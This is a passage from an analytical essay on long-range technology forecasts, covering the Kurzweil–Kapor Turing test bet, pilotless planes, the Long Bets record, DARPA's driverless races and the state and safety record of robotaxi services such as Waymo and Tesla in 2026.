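| Computer | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Foil 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Foil 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Foil 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

It fails the second, because its median is higher than only one foil's. If judges A and B had each swapped the computer with the foil one place above it, its median would have risen to 3, level with Foil 1 and above Foil 3. It would then have passed despite Judge C's low ranking.

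Even a computer that imitated a person perfectly could easily fail a trial. If the judges could not tell which of the four candidates was the computer, each would rank them at random and call the lowest one a machine. Across all possible rankings, the computer would pass 9 times in 16, or about 56% of the time.

A session consists of at least three trials, but Kurzweil did not specify how many the computer has to pass. If the three trials are independent, the perfect imitation has a 92% chance of passing at least one, a 59% chance of passing at least two and an 18% chance of passing all three. The committee has to write the detailed procedures, so it could decide the bet by choosing how many passes to require.

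Extra sessions can only help Kurzweil, since one early pass is enough. He or any other committee member may call a session before the final one in 2029, as long as they raise the money for it. The Long Now Foundation may also call one, but doesn't have to hold more than two early sessions. Under the strictest reading, which requires all three trials, two early sessions and a final one would raise the perfect imitation's chance of passing from 18% to 44%. The rules do not specify who pays for the final session.

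The committee also decides how expert the judges should be. Kapor had in mind a smart judge "bent on exposing" the machine, and Kurzweil a competent one, but neither put a qualification in the rules. The choice matters because, in the Loebner Prize contest, people who knew computers could easily spot programs that fooled members of the public. Kurzweil's and Kapor's representatives are likely to disagree about the judges, so the third member may have the deciding vote.

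A smaller problem has appeared since 2002. The rules define a human as someone whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, even through "the use of an external computer". This definition was probably meant to prevent outside help during the interviews, but taken literally, it could exclude anyone who regularly works with a chatbot. Kurzweil and Kapor can agree to change a rule that proves unfair or impossible to carry out.

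### Mundie against Schmidt

The bet on pilotless planes has no comparable set of published procedures, and its wording varies between sources. Uniting Aviation gives it as "by 2030, commercial passengers will routinely fly in pilotless planes". Baer and colleagues write "commercial airline passengers", and The Oakland Tribune (2002) has "pilotless airliners". A small air taxi might count as a plane with commercial passengers, but it would not be an airliner. Mundie and Schmidt each put up $1,000.

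Mundie reasoned that planes could already fly themselves, so pilots were there only in case something went wrong. He expected computers to become about 4,000 times more powerful over the next 18 years (twelve doublings, one every 18 months). As more of the world's infrastructure came to depend on computers, the industry would have to learn to build machines that "just don't fail", and he thought five or ten years of hard work might be enough. He also expected computers to take over air traffic control from people using radar screens and radios.

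The growth in computing power is the most precise part of this argument but the least relevant, because slow computers were not what had kept pilots on board. The hard part, as with the Trident, was proving that automatic systems were safe enough, and faster chips do little to help with that. The case for pilotless planes therefore depended on Mundie's forecast about reliability, which was not based on a trend.

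Schmidt, a pilot himself, replied that he did not think a pilot's training and timing in an emergency, such as an engine failure on take-off, could be transferred to a machine. He added that automated planes would have to queue to land with older ones flown by people, while controllers changed their instructions by voice at the last minute. He also thought the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, changed so slowly that certification and adoption would take at least 50 years. By that estimate, pilotless airliners could not arrive before 2052, even if the technology had been ready in 2002.

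Schmidt claimed more than he needed to win the bet. He wrote that by 2030 no licensed carrier would be able to fly without at least one pilot "in the pilot seat" supervising. A single approved cargo flight with an empty cockpit would disprove that claim, but Schmidt would still win, because Mundie needs passengers to fly routinely on pilotless planes.

Nobody defined "routinely". It could mean that a regular pilotless service exists, that most travellers could choose one, or that a certain share of passengers use one. A pilotless air taxi that flew every day and carried 5,000 people a year would be routine for its customers, but they would make up about one in a million of the world's airline passengers. Nobody defined "pilotless" either, but Mundie's example of military drones and Schmidt's mention of a pilot in the seat suggest that both meant a plane with no pilot on board. These definitions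 would matter if the bet were close, which is unlikely because every airliner still has pilots in 2026.

### The record of Long Bets

Baer and colleagues announced seven bets when Long Bets opened. They make a useful sample, though a very small one, because the list dates from before anyone knew the results:

| Prediction announced in May 2002 | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shops will print more than half of all books sold, on demand | 2010 | False |
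| Blogs will outrank the *New York Times* website in searches for the top news stories | 2007 | True |
| The main US business and general newspapers will call Russia the world leader in software | 2012 | False |
| The US men will win the football World Cup before the Boston Red Sox win baseball's World Series | None needed | False (Red Sox won in 2004) |
| A computer will pass the Turing test | 2029 | Not yet due |
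| Airline passengers will routinely fly in pilotless planes | 2030 | Not yet due |
| The universe will eventually stop expanding | None | Cannot be settled by any date |

One of the four settled predictions came true. The actor Ted Danson won the football bet, which was the first to produce a winner. The investor Esther Dyson lost the bet about Russian software, according to the Long Now Foundation's *Long Bets 02013 Update* (2013).

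Long Bets never grew into the large public record that its founders hoped for. By February 2017, after 15 years, it had registered 29 bets, of which 9 had finished. Visitors had also posted hundreds of predictions that nobody had bet against. Of those whose deadlines had passed, more than three were false for every one that was true, even with generous judging. The people who posted them had paid a $50 fee and presumably thought they were more likely than not to be right, so as a group they were badly overconfident.

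Later results were similar. The Long Now Foundation's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020* (2020) assessed nine unchallenged predictions for that year. It judged two true, one partly true and four failed. The other two, about nuclear fusion and an ice-free Arctic, had some months left but later failed as well. Both successful predictions concerned wind and solar power. The foundation accepted one of them, that renewables would supply 75% of new American generation, because of an official forecast of 76% made that January, before most of the new generation had been built.

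Neither count is a base rate for expert forecasts. Some of the predictions were eccentric, such as that a vehicle with no propellant would land on the Moon and that people would be able to fax clothing. Sensible predictions may also have been more likely to attract a challenger and become bets, leaving the worst ones unchallenged. But the foundation chose its nine for an article and may have preferred entertaining ones.

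In 2002 the science writer John Horgan bet the physicist Michio Kaku that nobody would win a Nobel Prize for a unified theory of physics by 2020. Nobody did, so Horgan, the sceptic, won the only bet that was settled on time in 2020. He had advertised the prediction before Kaku accepted it. The astronomer Martin Rees also predicted in 2002 that bioterror or a laboratory error would cause a million casualties, but nobody bet against him until 2017.

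Experts in other settings have been just as reluctant to bet. Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker spent three years trying to collect bets from AI researchers for a magazine column, as they describe in *Betting on bets*. Almost everyone liked the idea, but the column published only three full bets, each after personal persuasion and months of writing. The paper attributes this to the lack of professional credit, the difficulty of finding a real disagreement and the 50% chance of being publicly wrong. If researchers avoid bets for these reasons, those who do bet are probably bolder or fonder of publicity than their colleagues.

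### Why the stakes are not probabilities

Long Bets requires both sides to stake the same amount, so the terms of a bet, unlike prices on a prediction market, don't show whether a bettor is 55% sure or certain. The investor Ted Seides thought his firm had an 85% chance of winning a ten-year bet against Warren Buffett that hedge funds would do better than the stock market, but he staked the same amount as Buffett. He lost the bet. Seides also expected good publicity, which would have been a reason to bet even at a lower chance. According to *The Million Dollar Long Bet*, Kapor was willing to double, triple or quadruple his stake against Kurzweil, but the register records only the $20,000.

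Long waits make the stakes even harder to interpret, because the money could have been earning more elsewhere. Suppose that a donor can earn 7% a year by investing independently, while money held by Long Bets earns 3% after the foundation takes its share. If the donor bets $1 at even odds for *t* years and wins with probability *p*, the charity can expect 2*p* × 1.03ᵗ dollars. Without the bet it would get 1.07ᵗ. The bet is worthwhile only if

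*p* > ½ × (1.07 / 1.03)ᵗ.

To break even, a donor needs a 54% chance of winning a two-year bet and a 73% chance of winning a ten-year bet. For bets longer than about 18 years, the required chance exceeds 100%, so even a donor certain to win would raise more by not betting.

That limit depends on the 3%. *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019) assumes instead that the stakes earn the full 7% and that the foundation keeps half the growth. Two stakes of $1,000 then become about $2,967 in ten years, compared with $1,967 for one stake invested alone, so the donor needs a 66% chance of winning. On this assumption the requirement keeps rising but never reaches 100%:

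| Length of bet | Chance of winning needed if stakes earn 3% | Chance needed if stakes earn 7% and the foundation keeps half the growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 54% | 53% |
| 10 years | 73% | 66% |
| 18 years | 99% | 77% |
| 27 years (Kapor and Kurzweil) | Over 100% | 86% |

Under the more favourable assumption, Kapor and Kurzweil would each have had to be at least 86% sure of winning to expect the bet to raise more for charity than investing the money would. They could not both have been right to be so sure. Probably neither was betting mainly to raise money, and we can infer from their equal stakes only that each was willing to be publicly associated with the result.

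## 2000 to 2021: driverless vehicles and their missed dates

### The military targets for 2010 and 2015

In October 2000 the US Congress set a goal that one third of deep-strike aircraft, which attack targets far inside enemy territory, would be unmanned by 2010, and one third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. The goal was in section 220 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2001. It was not a prediction, but Congress added $146 million to speed up the technology and presumably thought the dates were possible. Remotely controlled vehicles would have counted, such as a tank steered by a soldier a mile away, so in that respect the targets were easier to meet than the goal of a car that drives itself.

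Gertler (2012), in *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems*, told Congress that the armed forces had no unmanned deep-strike aircraft at the time. The main attempt to build one began as a light, almost disposable craft for attacking air defences. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Toward an Unmanned Bomber*, the Air Force then decided it wanted an aircraft that could loiter deep in enemy airspace. Such an aircraft would be large and expensive, and might compete for money with piloted planes that the Air Force valued more. GAO, the congressional auditor, reported in *Defense Acquisitions* that Congress cut the Air Force's funding for the programme by almost half in fiscal year 2005. The Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2006. In 2010 it had two aircraft from a successor project, both for demonstration only.

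The military therefore missed the first target, although by Gertler's count its drone fleet grew from 167 aircraft in 2002 to nearly 7,500 in 2010, or 41% of all military aircraft. It would have met a target of one third of all military aircraft. But more than 5,300 of the drones were Ravens, small reconnaissance planes that a soldier launches by hand. Without them, the unmanned share falls to about 16%. Another 215 were Predators and Reapers. Many of these carried missiles, but they were slow, developed from a reconnaissance design, and could not have survived against strong air defences.

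The wording of the ground target changed. Section 220 covered all operational ground combat vehicles. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032* applied the target only to the Army's Future Combat Systems, a planned family of new vehicles. The Pentagon cancelled that family in 2009, so by 2015 there was no such fleet against which to measure the one-third target. FedScoop, a news site, later described the goal as 30% of all Army vehicles, which would include supply trucks.

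The Army missed the target on any of these readings. Its acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, said the goal was "pretty aggressive" and had proved too expensive and technically difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says*. Ground robots had been useful for dealing with roadside bombs, and by October 2006 they had gone out to more than 11,000 suspected or actual ones, but they were not combat vehicles. The Army began developing a robotic combat vehicle in 2019 and changed course in May 2025 because of the vehicle's complexity and rising cost, according to IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy*.

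### The DARPA races

The 2015 target led the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, to offer $1 million for the fastest vehicle to drive itself 142 miles across the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. DARPA thought the 2015 deadline was so tight that a prize would be the quickest and cheapest way to bring new people into the field.

Fifteen teams qualified for the race on 13 March 2004, and two withdrew before the start. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) lists what happened to the rest. One vehicle flipped at its first right-angled turn, another got tangled in wire, and a third stopped on a steep hill because its software did not apply enough throttle. A football-sized rock stopped a fourth. The vehicle that went farthest, from Carnegie Mellon University, left the road on a mountain switchback after 7.4 miles, about 5% of the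 course.

DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race on 8 October 2005, over 132 miles. Of the 23 vehicles that started, all but one travelled at least seven miles and five finished, four of them within the ten-hour limit. The fifth, a truck weighing many tons, stopped for the night and finished the next morning. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours 53 minutes, averaging 19.1 miles per hour.

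These distances exaggerate the improvement somewhat. In 2004 the vehicles reached mountain switchbacks within the first eight miles, while the 2005 route began on a dry lake bed and had its hardest pass at the end. The median vehicle in 2005 covered only 26 miles. But five vehicles drove the whole route, including the pass, and teams had learned the exact route only two hours before they started.

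The improvement came mainly from software. DARPA (2006) concluded that every vehicle in the second race was mechanically capable of finishing, and that the winners were better at learning to tell passable ground from impassable. Stanley was an ordinary Volkswagen with five laser scanners, a camera, radar and satellite positioning. Its computers combined the readings into a map of where it could drive, then chose a direction and speed. The lasers could identify flat ground only near the car, so the software learned what that ground looked like in the camera image and searched for more of it further ahead. This let Stanley drive faster than its lasers alone would have allowed. The team also had a complete prototype running ten months before the race, and spent that time testing it in the desert.

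In both races, DARPA kept other traffic off the route, and a crew with a remote emergency stop followed each vehicle. For the third race, in November 2007, it built a course of about 60 miles on the streets of a disused air base in Victorville, California. The cars had to obey traffic law, give way at junctions and share the road with one another and with human drivers, but there were still no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Six of the eleven finalists finished, and Carnegie Mellon won.

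In just over three and a half years, the best vehicles had gone from failing on an empty desert track to driving in light traffic. It was reasonable to expect more progress. Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams for a driverless car project in 2009, and within a few years companies were naming dates for the arrival of driverless vehicles.

### What the companies promised

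The table lists seven well-known promises that were due by the end of 2021. People remember them partly because they failed, so they do not show how often the industry's promises fail.

| Who, and when | What they promised | Due | Stage of arrival promised | Result at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | "count on one hand" the years until "ordinary people can experience this" | September 2017 | Public use | Arguable: selected families rode, with safety drivers |
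| Nissan, August 2013 | "multiple, commercially-viable Autonomous Drive vehicles" | 2020 | Cars ready for sale | False: its cars on sale still needed an attentive driver |
| Ford, August 2016 | A "high-volume, fully autonomous" Level 4 vehicle in a ride service | 2021 | Paid public service, in large numbers | False: Ford had postponed it to 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Driverless fleets will provide "the majority of Lyft rides" | September 2021 | Routine use | False: people drove nearly all of them |
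| Elon Musk, Tesla, October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" | End of 2017 | Demonstration | False: Tesla had not done it |
| General Motors, November 2017 | "commercial launch at scale" in dense cities | 2019 | Paid public service, in large numbers | False: its subsidiary Cruise had postponed the launch |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | "over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | Paid public service, in large numbers | False: there were none |

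Brin's promise came closest to being kept because it was the vaguest. In April 2017 Google's project, by then called Waymo, invited families around Phoenix, Arizona, to use its cars. These ordinary people did experience the technology, but with an employee behind the wheel. Brin was right if "this" meant a car that steers itself, but not if it meant a car that needs no driver.

Most of these forecasts were for dates no more than five years away, and the three shortest, from General Motors and Musk, were for dates about two years away or less. A company might be expected to know what it could do in that time. The pandemic, which Ford partly blamed for its delay, began after three of the seven deadlines had passed. The companies also had commercial reasons to name early dates, since they were competing for investors, engineers and partners. Tesla had been selling a "Full Self-Driving" option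 since 2016, and buyers would pay more for it if the software seemed nearly ready.

Companies had an incentive to announce optimistic dates, but engineers who had less to gain from optimism were often wrong too. The larger problem was that nearly all driving is easy, and most of the danger comes from the small part that is difficult.

### Rare situations

In 2013, American drivers killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Suppose a driverless car handles everything perfectly except certain unusual situations, which it meets once every million miles, and one in ten of those ends in a death. It would kill ten people per 100 million miles, about nine times the human rate. Google's cars drove 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. Over that distance, a fleet with this fault would probably have met only one or two such situations, and most likely nobody would have died.

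Fixing how a car handles one strange situation does little if there are thousands of others, each with its own cause. Michie's trip to the tobacconist illustrates the same problem, since programmers cannot list in advance everything that might happen on a street. Learning from data helps, but the data contain few examples of anything that happens once in a million miles.

In March 2018, a test car belonging to the taxi company Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crossing. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it changed the classification it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path.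 Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crossings.

Uber stopped testing on public roads for months, and in 2020 agreed to sell the division. Two years before the crash, RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) had described a dilemma for regulators. Putting imperfect cars on the road early might save more lives overall because they would improve faster, but the backlash after an inevitable crash might stop the industry. To avoid both delay and a backlash, a company needed to know how safe its cars were before it removed the driver.

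### How many miles would prove a car safe?

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, of the American policy institute RAND, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how much test driving it would take to show that driverless cars are safe. They began with the easiest case, in which the test cars never kill anyone.

If a car causes a death with probability *F* in each mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than *F*, the fleet must drive far enough that a car with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

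(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3.0 / *F*.

At the human rate, *F* is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and *n* is 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. The thirty million landings for the Trident's automatic landing system came from the same calculation, 3.0 divided by one in ten million.

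Even this understates the difficulty, because a good car would often fail the test. The test is set so that a car exactly as safe as a human driver has a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe has a 22% chance. If one death occurs, the fleet needs about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

A more realistic test allows for deaths and compares the rates. Suppose the cars really are 20% safer than people, with a rate λ of 0.872 × 10⁻⁸ against the human rate *H* of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. For 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the required mileage is

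*n* = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*H* − λ))² ≈ 11 billion miles.

The hundred cars would need about 500 years. The required mileage is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the two rates, so a small improvement takes far more driving to confirm than a large one. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety".

One reply is that deaths are the wrong thing to count. Injuries and minor crashes are far more common, so evidence about them accumulates sooner:

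| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no such event to show the cars are no worse | Miles to show the cars are better, if they are 20% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The third column is unrealistic for crashes, since no car can avoid every driver who runs into it. Google's fleet had 11 crashes in 1.3 million miles, most of them too minor to report, and two involved injuries. Human drivers would have had about one reported injury over the same distance, so the numbers were far too small to show which was safer. The last column is also pessimistic if driverless cars are much better than human drivers. If they injured people half as often, it could take under 30 million miles to demonstrate that they were safer, and a company can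 drive that far in a few years.

Fewer minor crashes do not guarantee fewer deaths, because machines may make different mistakes from people. They may avoid the common bumps in car parks but occasionally fail to recognise a person in the road. The figures for human drivers are also uncertain, because many crashes go unreported. A major software update also changes how a car drives, so strictly speaking its safety record has to start again.

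Engineers can also test driverless cars in simulation. When a safety driver takes over, they can replay the moment on a computer and estimate what the car would have done alone. They can also test rare situations by running thousands of variations on a near miss. Simulation is probably the best way to find faults before they hurt anyone, but it is weaker as proof of safety, because engineers have to model how other people would have reacted and can simulate only situations they have met or imagined. Kalra and Paddock recommended using it alongside road tests and small pilot services, but warned that some uncertainty would remain when the cars went on sale.

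The mileage figures explain why a cautious company would keep its safety drivers for years after the cars began to seem competent, and why it would start somewhere small. They do not by themselves explain the missed dates, because Arizona law never required this kind of proof for a taxi service.

### Phoenix, 2020

Waymo began charging passengers near Phoenix in December 2018, with safety drivers still in most of the cars. In October 2020 it opened a driverless service to the general public, covering about 50 square miles of suburbs with wide streets and little rain.

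That month Waymo also published its safety record in the area. Its cars had driven 6.1 million miles with safety drivers during 2019, and 65,000 miles with no driver during 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. It counted 47 collisions and other contacts, of which 18 were real and 29 came from simulations of moments when the safety driver had taken over. None was likely to have caused severe injury. The driverless mileage was about one four-thousandth of what the RAND calculation required, so Waymo relied on the simulations, its miles with safety drivers and the limits of the area.

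The service was Level 4, was open to the public and charged for rides. That was most of what Ford had promised for 2021, but a different company ran the service and it was not "high-volume". If Brin meant a car without a driver, ordinary people waited eight years for it instead of five, or 1.6 times as long as he predicted. That is a much smaller error than Simon and Newell's on chess.

Forecasts of how widely driverless cars would be used were much less accurate. Lyft expected them to provide most of its rides by September 2021, and in 2017 it was giving more than a million rides a day in total. Early in 2020, Waymo was giving between 1,000 and 2,000 rides a week around Phoenix, at most a tenth of them without a safety driver.

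## 2022 to 2026: driverless taxis in service and the predictions they meet

### Cruise

In June 2022 Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco, where driving is much harder than in the Phoenix suburbs, where Waymo already ran its service. In August 2023 California allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides all over San Francisco, day and night.

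On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her too and stopped. Then, without detecting that she was underneath, it pulled over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars, and Cruise stopped its driverless rides everywhere. General Motors gave up the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

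By the end of October 2023, Cruise had no driverless service in any of the cities a reader had listed that July, when Christiano conceded his bets. Long-range forecasts rarely allow for such setbacks, because forecasters tend to extend a trend in cities or miles and ask only how fast it will grow. Suppose a leading company has a 10% chance each year of a setback that stops it. Its chance of getting through a seven-year forecast without one is 0.9⁷, or 48%. The industry as a whole is less likely to stop, since with two such companies and unrelated setbacks, the chance that both stop within the seven years is 27%.

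California's order taking robotaxis off the streets suspended only Cruise, and Waymo kept expanding. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) nonetheless described sceptics as "ultimately validated" by the order.

### The services in late 2026

Waymo was operating in five US cities at the end of 2025: San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. In 2026 it added Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando and Nashville, and at the start of September it opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) gives the resulting total as 14 cities. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas at the same time.

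The date a city "opened" is also debatable. Waymo began carrying passengers in Dallas in February, but only from its waiting list. It opened the service to everyone on 4 August, according to its short announcements, *From the road* (2026). San Diego and Tampa took only about six weeks to open to everyone, according to the 14 October post.

In February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 cars, which each week drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides (Waymo, 2026). By August it was giving about 500,000 rides a week. Most of them were probably in California. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites regulators' data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week. Waymo's weekly rides have grown at least 250-fold since early 2020, but they are still less than a tenth of Lyft's in 2017.

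Tesla has nearly done what it announced, several years late. In January 2026 it began removing supervising employees from some of its taxis in Austin, and by August the Austin fleet appeared to be running without them (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). On 2 November Fort Worth became the seventh city where Tesla's taxis have no staff on board, after Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 (2026, *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启*). Tesla still uses safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area.

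Tesla's robotaxis operate in half as many cities as Waymo's, but the gap in miles is far larger. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reported that Tesla's unsupervised total rose from 380,000 miles in late July to just over a million on 3 September. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab hits the road as Robotaxi fleet reaches 'one million miles'* put Waymo's lead at 200 million miles. Americans drive almost nine billion miles a day, so all the miles Waymo's cars have ever driven without a driver equal about half an hour of the country's driving.

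Zoox has charged for rides in Las Vegas since August. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go was giving more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, and its smaller competitors Pony.ai and WeRide also ran driverless taxis.

### Remote staff

All of the American services rely on remote staff. When a Waymo taxi meets something it can't interpret, it sends a question and its camera images to an employee, who might tell it to ignore a dead traffic light or go around a parked truck. The car still steers and brakes itself. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that these employees work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and that only a special team in the United States can move a stopped car. That team can do so at 2 miles per hour. Tesla told US senator Edward Markey that its remote staff occasionally drive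 its cars, at up to 10 miles per hour.

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies about the use of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles. His office's resulting report argues that the practice raises questions about how autonomous the cars are, and Markey has called for federal oversight, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

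The companies do not publish how often their cars request remote help. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote at the start of 2025 that reports put it at once every one to two miles. A year later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) put it at once every few miles. Waymo's figures make the first estimate hard to believe. Its cars drive four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour, and it has about 70 remote employees on duty at any time, so each covers about 340 miles of driving an hour. At one request every one to two miles, each employee would receive a new one every 10 to 20 seconds. At one every five miles, they would have about 50 seconds for each, which is just about possible.

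On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for confirmation to a person, and that day they passed more than 7,000 dark signals. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and stationary taxis blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service. Waymo said afterwards that it would change the software so that the cars could act more decisively in a power cut.

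### Where the cars can go

Each service works only inside a mapped area, which the company enlarges in steps. In late October, Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage in five places (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Some roads inside an area may still be off limits. When Waymo opened to everyone in Dallas, its cars did not yet take passengers on freeways or drop them at the airport. On 19 May 2026, Waymo pulled back from freeway driving after several safety incidents, according to Brooks in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

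Weather is the least tested limit on driverless taxis. Waymo's first five cities get little or no snow, and its first winter of public service in Denver, where snow is common, is just beginning.

Even on familiar roads, driverless cars cause problems that crash statistics don't record. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reported in July that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, had found a "pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of police, fire and ambulance crews and had told the companies to fix it. Crowds heading for San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks that year were caught in traffic jams lasting hours, which Brooks blames on Waymo's taxis.

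### Crash rates

The best evidence on safety comes from Waymo's own researchers. In a peer-reviewed 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and human drivers' crashes from records for the same types of vehicle and road in the same areas. For both groups they counted every vehicle in a crash, whoever was at fault.

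Waymo's cars were in 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Junction collisions that injured someone were 96% less common (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those that set off an airbag were 91% less common (76% to 98%). The researchers divided crashes into eleven types and found none that was significantly more common with Waymo.

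A separate comparison by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims, which depend more on who was to blame. Waymo had two bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles, while human drivers would have had about 26 over the same distance.

Waymo's employees did the analysis using mileage that Waymo supplied, but the crash reports are public, so outsiders can check that half of the calculation. The human injury rate used as the benchmark is less certain because the researchers had to estimate the number of unreported crashes. The benchmark also covers drunk drivers and people in old cars with poor brakes. That is appropriate for judging whether Waymo makes the streets safer, but the comparison doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a sober, careful person in a new car.

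Hubbard found that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their miles in California without a passenger. A car with a human driver always has at least one person on board who could be injured, so some of the reduction in injuries may come from Waymo's empty cars rather than from better driving. The airbag figures largely avoid this problem, and they show almost as large a reduction.

Brooks also complains in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that Cruise's cars would freeze when a crash looked likely, and that the company could then say another driver had hit a stationary vehicle. This is a good reason to distrust any count of crashes judged to be the machine's fault, but it does not affect the comparison by Kusano and colleagues, which includes crashes in which someone else hits a stationary car.

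Deaths are still too rare for a reliable comparison between driverless taxis and human drivers. By RAND's calculation, a fleet needs 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than they are, and Waymo has driven a little over 200 million. Those miles weren't free of deaths either. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo wasn't to blame, but a count of every vehicle in a fatal crash would include it.

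### Predictions about cars for sale

Many of the older predictions were about cars that people could buy, but driverless cars arrived as taxis. On the Long Bets register, someone predicted that by 2025 no company, including Google, would have a fully autonomous car "marketed to the general public". In 2017 an experienced forecaster who reviewed the register gave the prediction a 20% chance of being right.

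The prediction came true in the ordinary sense of marketing a car, because nobody could buy a car that drove itself without supervision by the end of 2025. Tesla had sold its "Full Self-Driving" option for years, but the owner had to keep watching the road. If marketing includes selling rides, the prediction had already failed in October 2020, when Waymo opened its driverless service near Phoenix to the public. The first reading is better, because the prediction is about a car and not a service. The forecaster's squared error is 0.64 on that reading, which is terrible, and 0.04 on the other, which is good.

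A deadline one year later could have made the wording even stranger. In October 2026 Tesla said that customers might receive its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, before the end of the year. Dow (2026) writes in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that they would not be able to use it. NHTSA is investigating whether the Cybercabs in Austin break federal safety standards. Bode explains in *robotaxis* that Zoox had obtained an exemption for its own cars without steering wheels, but Tesla had not.

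Forecasters on Metaculus made similar assumptions about ownership. Their last estimate on a question by Anthony (2017), which closed in January 2020, was that half of new cars sold in the United States would be fully autonomous by December 2031. With five years to go, the share is still zero. They had been more cautious about the near future. At the start of 2016, they gave a 35% chance on *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* (zavaindar, 2015), which resolved as "no".

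### Carmack against Atwood

John Carmack wins his bet with Jeff Atwood if Level 5 cars are "commercially available for passenger use" in major cities by 1 January 2030. Level 5 taxis would count, even if no one sells such a car. Atwood defines a major city as any of the ten most populous in the United States. Waymo already serves six of those: Los Angeles, Houston, Phoenix, San Antonio, San Diego and Dallas.

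Carmack still needs Level 5, which no company had claimed to have by January 2026, according to Brooks. There isn't much money in going from Level 4 to Level 5, which means driving anywhere a person could. A company that can serve a whole city in all but the worst storms would probably rather expand to another city than develop cars that can drive on dirt tracks in Montana.

Under the terms, the journey must also require "zero human attention or interaction". Atwood was probably thinking of the passenger, but read literally, the phrase would rule out a car that sends an employee in Arizona a question about a traffic light. This wording could become the main point of dispute if a company claims Level 5 in 2029.

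Forecasters have treated the bet as close to even. In January 2025, the median forecast for Level 5 on the Metaculus question *When will these degrees of self-driving car autonomy be developed* was 28 November 2029, five weeks before the deadline. The middle half of the forecasts ran from September 2026 to May 2036. By September 2025, the median had moved earlier, to August 2029. In July 2025, traders on Manifold, a play-money betting site, gave a 43% chance that consumers would be able to get a Level 5 car by 2030.

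These odds seem too generous to Carmack. Many of the forecasters may have been thinking of a taxi that works well in most big cities, which Waymo could plausibly have by 2030 without reaching Level 5.

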